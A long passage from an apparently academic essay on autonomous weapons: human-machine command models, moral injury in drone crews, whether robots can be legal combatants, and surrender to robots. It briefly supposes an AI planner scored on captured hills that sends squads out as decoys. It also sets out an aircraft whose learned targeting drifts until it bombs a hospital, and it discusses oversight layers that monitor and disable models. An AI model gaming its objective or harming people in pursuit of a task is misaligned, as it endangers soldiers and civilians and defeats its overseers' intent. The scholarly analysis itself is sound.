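These steps vary in strength. AI and robots have both improved a lot since 2023, so the first depends on planning software staying ahead of machines that can clear a building. If robots catch up, there will be fewer soldiers for the software to direct. The fourth step is plausible but not inevitable, since the West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received from an AI. However, the AI had not first given them months of correct advice. Scharre doubts that competition will make armies adopt everything that works. He expects them to welcome machines that react quickly but to hesitate over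 one that does something "spooky and weird" whose value appears only later. Sparrow recalled that people who predicted that AI would outperform humans became cagey when he asked if they would build submarines with no room for a crew.

The two sides even disagree about how to classify C-RAM, an automated gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. American doctrine requires a person to authorize each engagement, and Scharre considers the weapon a prime example of a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to overrule it. Records of how often operators refuse to authorize an engagement, and whether they had good reason, would help settle the disagreement.

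The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. Sparrow and Henschke accept that if an AI directs a squad and a captain directs the AI, the squad is part of a minotaur and the company is a centaur.

### Handlers and war elephants

Nathan Wood argues that autonomous weapons are legally tools, but he also thinks soldiers should not treat them like hammers. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with opaque AI, where nobody can follow how the system gets from input to output, should see themselves as *handlers*, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. He objects to the image of the centaur because it fuses person and machine into one body, which hides the fact that the machine, like a dog, may do something its human partner did not intend.

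In Wood's account, trust comes from familiarity. A dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist does, even though the psychologist knows far more about dog behavior. A handler should therefore work with an AI system from its training onward, learn what data shaped it, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick it. The handler then gets a feel for when it fails, and knows that its behavior in unfamiliar surroundings is uncertain. An officer can order an attack, but the handler must halt it if using the system would be too dangerous for civilians. The handler is responsible for what the system does, much as a dog handler is responsible for a bite.

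Wood wants handlers to treat machines as collaborators because this keeps people alert, though he still holds that machines only execute processes. He also lists ways the comparison with dogs fails. For example, a fault in networked software can spread through many weapons at once, whereas a frightened dog makes one mistake in one place.

Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, take nearly the opposite view of opacity and would authorize for combat only systems that give clear, explainable reasons. Wood replies that people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds, and that a machine's explanation may itself be wrong. He is right that a plausible explanation is no substitute for testing. But soldiers can question a comrade, and a handler's confident sense of a system may be mistaken, or out of date after a software update.

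An earlier proposal, *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024), separates the handler's work from the fighting. It follows the example of King Pyrrhus, whom it credits with having a driver, or mahout, control the elephant while soldiers fought from a tower on its back. In the modern version, "AI operators" would watch the models that run the weapons, compare their behavior, and swap or disable any that malfunction, while soldiers supervise the weapons and fight the battle. Each weapon would have several models built in different ways, so that an enemy who learned to fool one could not disable them all.

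Communications are the obvious weak point, so Feldman and colleagues add AI "proxies" that learn by shadowing the human operators and take over when jamming cuts the link. If the models behave abnormally or have run too long without supervision, conventional software with fixed rules can withdraw the weapons from combat.

The ancient example also illustrates the main difficulty, which is that a proxy trained on ordinary battles may handle a new tactic no better than the weapons it supervises. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his elephants, which panicked and fled. Antigonus afterwards kept pigs among his elephants to accustom them to the animals. That helped against pigs, but the next enemy could try something else.

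The proposed design is untested, and it assumes that operators can read a model's internal activity quickly enough to intervene. Even if they can, a model can produce a bad plan while working normally, or behave strangely because it has detected something important. The operators would still add a useful check, because a soldier under fire would struggle to diagnose software, and they could at least report that three models disagree.

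### An order to cross open ground

Suppose a squad is lying at the edge of a field. An AI planner, which combines drone video with intercepted radio traffic, tells the squad to cross 200 meters of open ground at once. The planner gives no reason, but its plans have been right more often than the officers' plans. The move looks suicidal to the sergeant. The four accounts differ on who decides whether to cross.

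| Account | Who decides on the crossing | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | The sergeant or an officer, with the planner's advice | The person who decided |
| Minotaur | In practice, the planner | Someone higher in the chain of command |
| Handler | An officer, unless the handler judges that the planner does not know this kind of ground | The handler, for relying on the planner |
| War elephant | The sergeant or an officer, after an operator reports on how the models are behaving | The person who decided, and the operator for leaving a faulty model running |

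Legally, the planner cannot give an order, because it has no rank. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a work on military responsibility for autonomous weapons, states that every military unit, human or machine, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces, and that people who receive orders keep some discretion in interpreting them. The instruction to cross is therefore only advice until an officer adopts it. If the company commander has told the squad to follow the planner all day, the sergeant has a real order, but it comes from the commander. The commander has decided to rely on the planner without deciding whether the squad should cross this particular field, just as the user of a loitering munition may choose a class of tanks as targets without choosing a specific tank.

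The planner's record still matters. Suppose that in 100 past decisions, the planner and the officers were both right 75 times, only the planner was right 15 times, only the officers were right 5 times, and neither was right 5 times. The planner was right 90 times overall and the officers 80. Of the 20 decisions in which exactly one side was right, the planner was right in 15. A sergeant who knows nothing else should side with the planner, while remembering that it is wrong in one in four such cases.

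But the sergeant may know of fresh tracks leading to a bunker across the field, which trees hide from the drones. The planner's overall record is then weak evidence about this case. The record also depends on what counted as "right". A planner scored on hills captured could have an excellent record and still send squads out as decoys. Sparrow and Henschke mention the fear that AI generals would use people as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful machine. They expect evidence about casualties to settle whether machines risk lives unnecessarily. It could, if armies count casualties when they score the planner.

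Ignoring the planner can also lead to deaths. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a commander who prefers a familiar but less precise human process over a better AI option is not morally innocent, because the commander accepts avoidable harm. An officer who overrules the planner out of unease and loses three soldiers on a slower route owes an explanation. If the planner has a good record, the burden of proof therefore shifts to whoever wants to overrule it.

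The record does not justify the order by itself. A private who reads terrain better than the lieutenant has no right to order the lieutenant across a field. The lieutenant has that authority because they were appointed and must answer for how they use it. An order to risk one's life also needs an objective worth the risk and no safer way of reaching it. The record is evidence about the danger, but somebody has to decide how much the objective is worth.

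Sparrow and Henschke also discuss deeper philosophical objections. A follower of Kant might say that a machine cannot respect soldiers as persons and so uses them as mere means. Republican thinkers, for whom freedom means not living under another's arbitrary power, might say that a machine's power is always arbitrary because the machine cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons. Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both objections but reply that human command has much the same faults. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and officers sometimes sacrifice soldiers' lives.

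This reply is less convincing against the republican objection. A lieutenant who has no time to explain an order can explain it the next day to an inquiry or to a dead soldier's parents, but the planner in this case cannot. An officer could answer for the plan instead, but only if the officer understood enough about it. This is already a practical problem. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide on AI target recommendations that they must answer for but cannot fully audit. Australia's defense AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but does not yet define the standard those commanders must meet.

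The squad should probably cross if an officer has approved the planner for moves of this kind, the terrain is similar to where the army tested it, and nobody present can see a danger that the planner may have missed. Soldiers already follow mine-detection dogs, which cannot explain themselves either. But a dog only indicates where explosives may be, while the planner has weighed the squad's lives against an objective. A one-line explanation would help a great deal. If the planner reported that the machine gun on the ridge had moved, the sergeant could look at the ridge.

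If the crossing goes wrong, the officer who adopted the plan should answer for it first, along with those who declared the planner fit for such decisions. The sergeant should answer for ignoring an obvious danger, but blaming the sergeant for failing to refute an unexplained plan in thirty seconds would create another moral crumple zone.

### Guilt for a machine's decision

Soldiers may feel responsible for deaths they did not decide on. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), an article by a US Navy officer, argues that people may become morally "enmeshed" with the machines they work with. The article is about *moral injury*, the damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their values. Its typical signs are guilt, shame and alienation, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) centers on fear. Some writers hope instead that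 autonomous weapons will spare soldiers the guilt of killing, and others fear that they will make soldiers indifferent to killing.

Alexander draws partly on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who treated a person and a tool as a single "collective". Latour wrote that when a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, the chimp plus the stick "reach" it, in the plural. Alexander extends the idea to a Marine and a rifle, and then to an operator and an autonomous weapon. The idea is suggestive, but using a plural verb for an operator and a weapon doesn't show that the operator will feel guilty.

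Alexander's argument from *moral luck*, the way moral judgments depend on things outside a person's control, is more persuasive. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would still find it disturbing if the driver felt nothing. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon that kills a family is in a similar position, and perhaps a worse one, since launching it was a choice to use force. Alexander also compares the operator to a company commander, who may feel the weight of a crime that a Marine committed alone.

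These examples show that a soldier can reasonably regret a death they did not decide to cause, but not that the soldier is to blame for it. A crew may find little comfort in being told that the machine chose the target, even when that is true.

Alexander calls the article a theoretical exploration and says the only existing data come from crews of remotely flown drones, where people take part in every decision to strike. Findings differ on how badly those crews suffer. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) cites a study in which 4.3 percent of Air Force drone operators reported moderate to severe PTSD symptoms. That is below the 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment but above the rate of less than 1 percent in military records. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (2026), a review by Xue, Sun and colleagues from Chinese military hospitals, cites a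 figure of 8.2 percent within 24 months for US Army operators. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that a 2023 review found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in crews who fly aboard their aircraft. But Alexander cites another study that found no significant difference in diagnosed mental health conditions between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft.

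Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers count cases. Medical records include only diagnosed ones, and crews may hide symptoms to protect their careers. PTSD is also a poor measure of moral injury, because its diagnosis usually requires exposure to a threat of death or serious injury, and drone crews are rarely in danger.

Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, measured moral injury directly in about 370 active-duty members of the drone force. Events that involved noncombatants, or left people feeling responsible, were most strongly linked to moral injury, especially the kind that comes from witnessing a wrong. Support from leaders mattered most for feelings of betrayal. The presentation does not report how many people had a moral injury, and its correlations cannot prove what caused it. Colon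 Rivera and colleagues also warn that those with the worst experiences may already have left.

The results support part of Alexander's argument, since they suggest that seeing a wrongful death can hurt someone who did not cause it. But responsibility seems to matter too, because Xue and colleagues report that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only watch. Autonomous weapons might therefore relieve operators of some guilt but not of the distress of watching.

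They could also add a new source of distress. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* analyzed a 2018 survey of 2,941 people. Among stressful experiences on deployment, the strongest predictors of moral injury were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond in a threatening situation. A sergeant who led a squad across a field on a planner's advice could feel responsible if one of its members died. A supervisor who sees a weapon choose the wrong target and cannot stop it in time is in a position similar to that of someone unable to respond to a threat.

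Congress ordered the Pentagon to study drone personnel within a year, so better evidence may arrive around the end of 2026. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the study should include analysts who examine combat images or assess targets. The study is unlikely to cover the short-range drone fighting seen in Ukraine. An anthropologist who spoke to DefenseScoop suggested adding communications staff, who watch the same video but may have no part in the decision to strike. Comparing them with the crews who fire would test fairly directly how much moral injury comes from deciding and how much from watching.

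## Could a machine be a combatant in law?

Alexander compares the operator of an autonomous weapon to the commander of a Marine who commits a crime, which puts the weapon in the place of a soldier. Current law does not treat the weapon as a soldier, but some lawyers have asked whether a machine that picks its own targets should still be classed as a weapon. The obvious alternative is to class it as a combatant.

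### The argument from decisions

The argument for treating an autonomous weapon as a combatant is that it resembles a combatant more than a rifle. Combatants are the ones who decide how to use weapons in hostilities, and an autonomous weapon decides how to use the weapons it carries.

Liu's 2012 article supplies much of the support. He describes an armed robot as a platform that carries guns or missiles but does no damage itself. It can also decide whether to use force, or strongly influence that decision. He concludes that such systems fall somewhere between weapons and combatants.

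The point about platforms proves little. A crewed bomber also carries weapons, yet nobody thinks the bomber itself is a combatant, and a Harpy carries only its own warhead. The argument depends instead on the claim that the machine decides.

Liu uses a definition from a German military manual to show how close a machine can come to the legal category of combatant. It describes combatants as persons who may take a direct part in hostilities, which means helping to use a weapon or weapon system "in an indispensable function". The manual's purpose was to separate combatants from other members of the armed forces, such as chaplains. But Liu observes that without the word "persons", the definition could in theory cover an autonomous weapon, since the weapon would not fire without its software.

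If the definition of a combatant did not mention persons, it would cover many weapon components, including a rifle's trigger, since the rifle cannot fire without it. Requiring a combatant to make decisions would exclude triggers, but whether machines make decisions is the point in dispute. On the tool view, a Harpy only compares signals with a list that someone else wrote.

Liu declines to call machines combatants because of the "profound implications" for the law of war. He adds that the protections the law gives combatants imply that machines are not combatants. He proposes that states negotiate a suitable category for these systems and a way of assigning responsibility for what they do. He had earlier studied private military companies, whose unclear legal category led to allegations of impunity, and he wanted to avoid the same problem with machines.

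### Whether legal review still applies

Article 36 requires legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". In *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36* (2016), Thompson Chengeta asks whether a fully autonomous system is a weapon at all. Governments define the word differently, but verbs such as "used" and "employed" recur in their definitions, and he infers that a weapon is an object that some agent uses. If no person has meaningful control over a system when it attacks, he argues, nobody is using it in that sense, so it has stopped being a weapon and become "more of a robot-combatant".

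Chengeta starts with a machine and adds human functions until reviewing it as a weapon no longer makes sense. This reverses a puzzle from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A soldier who drinks coffee to stay awake is obviously a person. Lin imagined stronger and stronger enhancements, from amphetamines to drugs that erase fear, ending with a fighter who has fangs and four muscular arms. At some point, perhaps, the army should start reviewing the soldier as a weapon.

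If Chengeta is right, passing a legal review shows very little. A reviewer might find that a robot causes no unnecessary suffering and that someone could aim it at a military target, but armies apply rules about age and mental capacity when they admit recruits. In his view, international law requires whoever uses force to be a human of sound mind and legal age who can take responsibility for it, so being able to follow the rules is not enough. A child might obey the law of war perfectly and still be barred from fighting, and a government may prosecute rebels who fought by the rules. He therefore opposes both forcing these machines into the weapons category and accepting them as combatants "through the back door".

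This leaves fully autonomous machines with no lawful place on the battlefield, as Chengeta presumably intends. But the requirement of real-time control is hard to defend. Nobody controls in real time which ship a sea mine will sink, yet states have always treated mines as weapons. Chengeta could answer that a mine makes no decisions, but his case would then depend, like the argument from decisions, on the claim that a more complicated machine does.

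His conclusion could also backfire, because a government that agreed its robot was not a weapon might skip the review altogether, and no treaty sets a test that a robot must pass to become a combatant. Article 36 probably still requires the review, since it covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, and sending out a machine to find its own targets is a method of warfare on any ordinary reading.

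Liu relies on the same breadth to argue for a stricter review that covers the platform, its software and its missiles together. He cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's account of the Predator drone, which American military lawyers first approved for surveillance. When it later received Hellfire missiles, they said the combination needed no review because they had already approved the drone and the missile separately. By that reasoning, an autonomous robot with an approved gun could enter service without anyone examining the software that decides when to fire. Chengeta agrees that if reviewers do apply the weapons rules, they should judge the robot and its weapons as one unit. He argues that an unpredictable robot might then count as indiscriminate even if every missile aboard is accurate.

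### Lawful as a weapon, unlawful as a soldier

Whether a machine is classed as a weapon or a combatant can determine whether using it is lawful. Crootof explains that a weapon is lawful if people can use it in a way that discriminates between soldiers and civilians, whereas a combatant must make the distinction itself. Suppose a ground robot recognizes tanks reliably but often mistakes farmers carrying tools for riflemen. It is lawful as a weapon, though its commander must send it only where there are tanks and no farmers. No army should let it fight as a combatant, because it cannot tell civilians from the enemy.

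The contrast shrinks as machines improve. When Crootof wrote in 2018, autonomous weapons could not distinguish targets as a combatant must. She cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had suggested in 2012 that robots might do so within ten years, and another roboticist, Sharkey, who believed they never would. Machines have since become much better at recognizing people and objects. A robot that could tell farmers from riflemen as well as an infantryman does would satisfy the principle of distinction whether the law called it a weapon or a combatant. Other differences would remain, since the law would still have to settle who answers for its mistakes.

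Crootof finds that both sides in the debate over banning autonomous weapons switch between labelling the machines as weapons and as soldiers when it suits them. Supporters of a ban describe the machines as bad soldiers that cannot follow the law, show mercy or stand trial. But when they argue that a ban would work, they compare the machines to blinding lasers, which states banned as weapons. Opponents of a ban say that a careful commander can use an autonomous weapon lawfully, like any other weapon, but then recommend it as a soldier that never gets tired, bored or vengeful. Crootof admits that she switched labels in her own earlier work.

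For example, Human Rights Watch (2019) warned the UN meeting that fully autonomous weapons would struggle to obey the rules on distinction and proportionality. Later that year, the campaign group Article 36 criticized this way of speaking in Richard Moyes's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). Moyes argued that the rule on proportionality binds people, as Wood argues about distinction. A complaint that a machine cannot apply the rule implies, by accident, that people have handed the duty over to the machine.

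Human Rights Watch could make the same objection without the error. It could say that a commander who has not weighed the civilian harm breaks the law by launching a machine that cannot weigh it. This version is stronger because it identifies the person at fault. It is also narrower, since it does not apply to a commander who weighed the harm and sent the machine to an empty area.

Using different labels for different purposes can be sensible. Crootof gives the example of self-driving trucks. It may make sense to treat the truck as a vehicle when applying a speed limit, and as something like a driver when deciding who is liable for a collision. But people cause confusion when they change labels mid-argument without explaining why the new one suits the question.

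The label also determines how a state prepares the machine for war. A combatant needs training in the law, but Crootof notes that such training assumes students already have common sense and the basic morality people learn by growing up in a society. Arkin proposed software that would stop a robot from firing unless the law and the army's own rules allowed it, but this would work only if the programmers had foreseen every situation. Others suggested machines that learn moral behavior from experience. Today's language models can explain the law of war fluently, which no machine could do in 2018, but an army would still have to test how such a system behaves in battle before relying on it. Those tests would be much like the legal review that the combatant label was supposed to replace.

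### Combatant status applied to a robot

If states declared a type of armed robot to be a combatant, each part of that status would have to apply to a machine.

The right to fight protects soldiers from being tried for killing enemy soldiers in battle. Courts don't try machines, so a robot would gain nothing from this right, but the people around it might. A civilian contractor who launches an autonomous weapon today is taking a direct part in hostilities without the right to do so. If the law treated the robot as the combatant, the contractor could claim to have only sent it to fight, without taking a direct part in the fighting.

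*Liability to attack* would hardly change. An enemy may already destroy an armed robot as a military object if doing so offers a definite military advantage at the time. Soldiers are lawful targets without that condition, even when asleep, so an obsolete robot in a depot would probably lose its protection from attack if it were classed as a soldier.

The combatant label would start to endanger people in cases of *surrender and injury*. If the duty to spare surrendering and wounded enemies covered robots, an infantryman who had shot away a robot's gun would have to stop firing, even though its mechanics could fit a new gun overnight. Medics would have to collect it along with the wounded. An engineer could easily make a robot signal surrender, but the rule exists to save human lives, so risking a soldier's life to spare a machine would make no sense. The law also doesn't need the label to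 deal with a robot that sends a false signal, because killing an enemy by pretending to surrender is already illegal and the people who programmed the trick would be responsible.

The mismatch is clearest when a machine is captured. Crootof notes that the Third Geneva Convention reserves prisoner-of-war status for "persons". Prisoners have to give only their name, rank, date of birth and serial number, and they go home when the war ends. A captured drone becomes the captor's property, and engineers can copy its memory, take it apart, or reprogram it and send it back against the army that built it. Prisoner-of-war status would forbid all of this, which would benefit only the army that lost the drone.

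*Punishment* requires someone who can commit a crime. A war crime needs a willful act, and Crootof wrote in 2018 that no machine could yet act intentionally or recklessly. Liu points out that the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. A few scholars disagree with the usual view that machines cannot be punished. Gabriel Hallevy has argued that criminal law could punish robots much as it punishes corporations. A court could order an army to delete a robot's software, but the army would bear the loss, and the deletion would not change how other robots behave unless an engineer retrained them. Courts have tried animals before. Medieval judges condemned several pigs to death and sent a dog to prison for a year. In 1522 a lawyer defending rats accused of destroying a barley crop successfully argued that the rats had not received proper notice of the trial.

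### How the label would affect the commander

Calling the machine a combatant could also excuse the person who launched it. A commander might read test results showing that a weapon sometimes mistakes ambulances for fuel trucks. If the commander then launches it over a road that both use and orders it to destroy fuel trucks, it may hit an ambulance.

If the machine is a weapon, Crootof says the commander can be criminally liable for using it despite foreseeing that it was reasonably likely to harm civilians. If it is a rogue soldier, the commander is directly liable only for ordering the crime or otherwise contributing directly to it, and the order mentioned only fuel trucks. A prosecutor might turn to command responsibility, because the commander had reason to know what could happen. But that doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine that intends nothing has not committed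 one.

If nobody could have foreseen the harm, no one is guilty under either label. Some lawyers want to extend command responsibility so that someone in nominal control is always liable. The law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed holding the official who procured the weapon responsible. Crootof considers it unjust to convict commanders for the actions of a machine they can neither predict nor punish. She would instead make states strictly liable, so that they pay for harm done by their autonomous weapons regardless of fault. That seems the better way to compensate victims, since courts would not first have to decide how to classify the machine. It is a weaker deterrent, because a rich government might come to regard the payments as a running cost.

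### Child soldiers

Crootof also compares autonomous weapons with child and animal fighters, who likewise act independently but cannot be held liable for war crimes.

A young child with a rifle may do something terrible without understanding it well enough to act willfully. The law responds mainly by punishing adults. Recruiting children under fifteen, or using them to fight, is itself a war crime, and Crootof reasons that commanders who do it should also be held responsible for the children's unlawful acts. Because there is always somebody to prosecute, comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers appeals to people who worry that no one will be held responsible for what the weapons do.

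But the ban on using child soldiers exists chiefly to protect children, and a machine needs no such protection. Commanders of child soldiers are guilty because they should never have sent a child to fight. Sending an autonomous weapon is not a crime, so a commander who sends one would not be guilty on the same grounds. States would have to ban the weapons for some other reason before they could apply the same rule.

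One warning about child soldiers does apply to machines. Radhika Coomaraswamy, then the UN's special representative for children in armed conflict, feared that if courts never prosecuted minors who committed serious crimes, commanders might give them "the dirtiest orders". An officer could likewise be tempted to give a machine a legally doubtful mission, unless whoever sends the machine has to answer for the result.

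### War dogs

Crootof thinks animals are in many ways the best comparison for autonomous machines. A dog acts on its own and sometimes unpredictably, but it cannot learn the law of war or form a guilty intention. Armies manage this by training dogs extensively and limiting their use. Dogs can also fail in the same way as software trained on unrepresentative data. In the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks, but practiced with their own tanks, which ran on diesel. German tanks ran on gasoline, so in battle the dogs went looking for the familiar smell of diesel.

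The comparison with animals helps people think about how to use the machines, as when Wood recommends that operators behave like dog handlers. It is of little use to lawyers, because almost no law covers animals that fight. According to Crootof, the only mention of animals in armed conflict in any law-of-war treaty is a ban on attaching booby traps to them or their carcasses. In 2014 the Taliban captured a British military dog and announced that it was not being mistreated, but the dog had no right to prisoner-of-war status. It is unclear who would be liable if a dog mistakenly carried a bomb under a school bus, although the scholar Karsten Nowrot suggests the handler. States that applied the law on animals to machines would therefore be free to do more or less as they liked.

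Crootof also argues that comparisons with soldiers, children and animals all exaggerate how independent the machines are. An army can rewrite a weapon's software or switch it to a mode in which a person approves every attack. An enemy who hacks it can take it over completely, which isn't possible with an animal.

### Weapons spread across a network

All four comparisons assume that the machine is a single, identifiable object. Crootof doubts that autonomous weapons will stay that way, just as cars did not stay "horseless carriages". She imagines a system of widely scattered sensors, unmanned vehicles and central computers. Each component might not count as an autonomous weapon or raise concerns in a legal review on its own, but together they could find and attack targets in an entirely new way.

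In a later article, Liu (2019) goes further and argues that the legal debate has stalled because lawyers treat autonomy as the defining feature of these weapons, which leaves each weapon somewhere between an agent and an object. He proposes looking at networks and systems instead. In his view, the familiar puzzles about autonomy are the easiest to solve, while networks and systems raise problems that the law has no ready answer for. He thinks these difficulties together support a moratorium on deploying the weapons.

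A network is a poor candidate for combatant status because that status belongs to individuals. Suppose a buoy detects a ship, a computer on land classifies it as hostile, and another program sends the nearest drone to sink it. It would be odd to call the drone a combatant when it only went where the program sent it. The program never observed the ship, and the buoy only detected it, so there is no individual to hold the status.

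The weapon label works better here, because a legal review can cover a whole system if the reviewers insist on it. Bondar and Mande's proposal to regulate targeting software along with the drones it directs would put the same idea into practice. A moratorium would be harder to draft. If the danger comes from combining parts that are mostly ordinary sensors and computers, states would have to specify which combinations the moratorium covered. Otherwise it might cover nearly every modern air-defense network or hardly anything.

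### Persons in the treaties

Existing treaties leave little room for a machine combatant. Ulgen, in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, collects provisions that presuppose human beings. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, militias qualify as belligerents only if they are led by "a person responsible for his subordinates". The regulations also require an officer to do everything possible to warn the authorities before bombarding a place, except in an assault. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by those under their control and to report any that occur.

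Some of these provisions prove less than others. The rule on militias requires a human commander but does not explicitly require the subordinates to be human. The Protocol's basic rule on distinction binds the "parties" to the conflict, usually states, and a state might claim to meet it by fielding a good recognition system. Ulgen replies that this would be difficult in practice where civilians and soldiers mix and the situation keeps changing. A firmer answer is that the Protocol places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide upon an attack.

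States wrote these treaties before anyone had built such machines, and could amend the treaties to make robots combatants, much as legislatures have made companies legal persons. But a company's legal status lets people make contracts with it, and it has property from which it can pay damages. Combatant status would give a robot protections it cannot benefit from and duties it cannot be punished for neglecting, so it is hard to see what states would gain by granting it.

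A post on the ICRC's law blog, *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law*, defends the orthodox position from a Chinese perspective. It argues that people design, program and use AI weapons, so people must answer for the consequences. The weapons should therefore not count as combatants, and nobody should use a machine's error as an excuse. The senior commanders and officials who decide to use a fully autonomous weapon would be criminally liable for any serious violation. Taken literally, this includes violations that nobody could have foreseen, which Crootof would consider unjust. The post also shows how hard it is to avoid the combatant label. A few paragraphs after rejecting it, the post says that AI weapons cannot be expected to respect proportionality, which treats them as if they had a combatant's duties.

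Governments have taken a similar position. According to the Arms Control Association, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report by consensus in November 2019 that endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce the full list in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. One principle requires people to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another requires a responsible chain of human command. Under a third, policy measures should not anthropomorphize these weapons.

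The principles carry some weight because states including the United States and Russia adopted them by consensus. But they are not binding law, and the states adopted them "without prejudice" to later discussions. The warning against anthropomorphism applies only to drafting policy. Article 36's commentary describes it as a useful reminder that probably adds little, because people mostly use anthropomorphic language by accident.

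The principles rule out blaming the machine, but they do not establish that a person decided on each target. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that in the same year the United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the experts' report. States had agreed that people must answer for what these weapons do, but not on how much control those people must have. Moyes describes how this could lead an army to authorize a weapon with so much freedom to act that its commander would be formally accountable for an attack but could not reasonably be called responsible for it.

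## Can a machine stand in a combatant's moral position?

States could amend their treaties to declare an armed robot a combatant, but no treaty could give it a human soldier's moral position. The enemy has to reckon with a soldier as an agent with aims and plans. Others can fairly blame or punish a soldier for a wrongful killing. In a long tradition of thinking about war, soldiers on opposite sides also have a reciprocal relation, in which each accepts that the other may try to kill them. A machine might have one of these features and lack the others.

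### The combatant's stance

Suppose an infantryman is hiding in a house while an armed robot searches the street outside. The robot checks doorways before windows and stops whenever it gets too far ahead of a second robot. He knows nothing about its software. To guess its next move, he will probably think of it as he would an enemy soldier and assume that it wants to find him, believes the house opposite is empty, and would rather not face him alone.

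*The Combatant's Stance* (Ohlin, 2016) gives this way of thinking its name. A soldier who takes the combatant's stance ascribes beliefs, desires and other mental states to a machine to understand and predict what it does in battle. Ohlin, a law professor, adapts the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett observed that people can predict what a chess computer will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that the prediction is the same whether or not the computer has any.

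Ohlin also proposes a "Turing Test for Combatancy". A computer passes Alan Turing's original test if someone exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a human. A machine would pass Ohlin's version if, seen from a distance, it behaved just like a human soldier. It would attack targets, protect its own side and, if programmed to, observe the law of war. An opponent could destroy it, avoid it or surrender to it, as with a human soldier. Ohlin uses "combatant" to mean anyone fighting as a soldier, not in its legal sense.

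Ohlin argues that even a soldier who simply blows up the robot relies on several judgments about it: that it is hostile, that it would fire if it could, that it is moving as it does to avoid detection, and that destroying it would help win the war. That seems right for a machine that maneuvers, though a sailor can avoid a sea mine without attributing beliefs to it. The stance is also most useful to people who have no better way to predict the machine. An army that captured a few of these robots and tested them for a month might predict them more accurately from a table of their reactions.

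Because the stance is useful, armies should teach soldiers to ask what an enemy machine is trying to achieve. The law of war also still applies in a fight against machines, whatever they are. Ohlin compares this to a war against an army of very young children, in which both sides would still have to obey the law even though no court could punish the children.

But predicting a machine's behavior by ascribing aims to it does not show that it is a moral agent. A hunter predicts what a wild boar will do by thinking about what it wants and fears, yet the boar is not morally responsible if it gores him. Ohlin agrees, and accepts that an enemy might be free to destroy such a machine after capturing it and that punishing it might make little sense.

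### Surrendering to a robot

Accepting a surrender requires more of a machine than fighting does, because soldiers who surrender stop defending themselves and rely on the other side not to shoot.

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to machines. In 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a small Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a ground robot that helped troops take prisoners in winter 2026, in close coordination with other forces. In the largest case, an operation in the Donbas region, Kyiv says it captured more than 250 Russians using both robots it had dropped behind enemy lines and "Trojan" armored carriers full of explosives (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine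 says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*).

People were steering the machines in at least two of these cases. The drone near Bakhmut had a crew, and Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) describes the Donbas robots as remote-controlled. Anyone who surrendered to them was surrendering to people through a machine, much as a ship's captain might surrender by radio. These cases therefore do not show that a machine can itself accept a surrender. Kyiv's figure also comes from one side in a war, and soldiers who are cut off may surrender to whatever is facing them.

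A soldier in a trench, though, cannot see whether anyone is steering the robot, which supports Ohlin's claim that he has to treat remote-controlled and autonomous robots alike. But when he surrenders to a remote-controlled robot, he relies on a person who has a duty to spare him and who can notice an unusual sign, such as a wounded man lifting only one arm. When he surrenders to an autonomous robot, he relies on software meant to recognize surrender and on the people who decided beforehand that it was good enough. If that robot stops firing, he has predicted its behavior correctly, like a hiker who plays dead in front of a bear, but the duty to spare him still belongs to the people who sent it.

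Fights between machines will probably become common. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a robot assault that Russian drones defeated, and reports that Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. In such fights, the people who need the combatant's stance may be far away at screens, trying to guess what the other side's robots will do next and whether a person is directing them.

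### Who answers for a bombed hospital

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy rocket launchers hidden around a city. The aircraft learns from its missions, and over several weeks its software comes to associate launchers with large generators and trucks that arrive at night. On its thirtieth flight, it bombs a hospital that has both. The aircraft passed every test before entering service. Its makers warned the army that it might sometimes choose a wrong target, but nobody foresaw an attack on a hospital.

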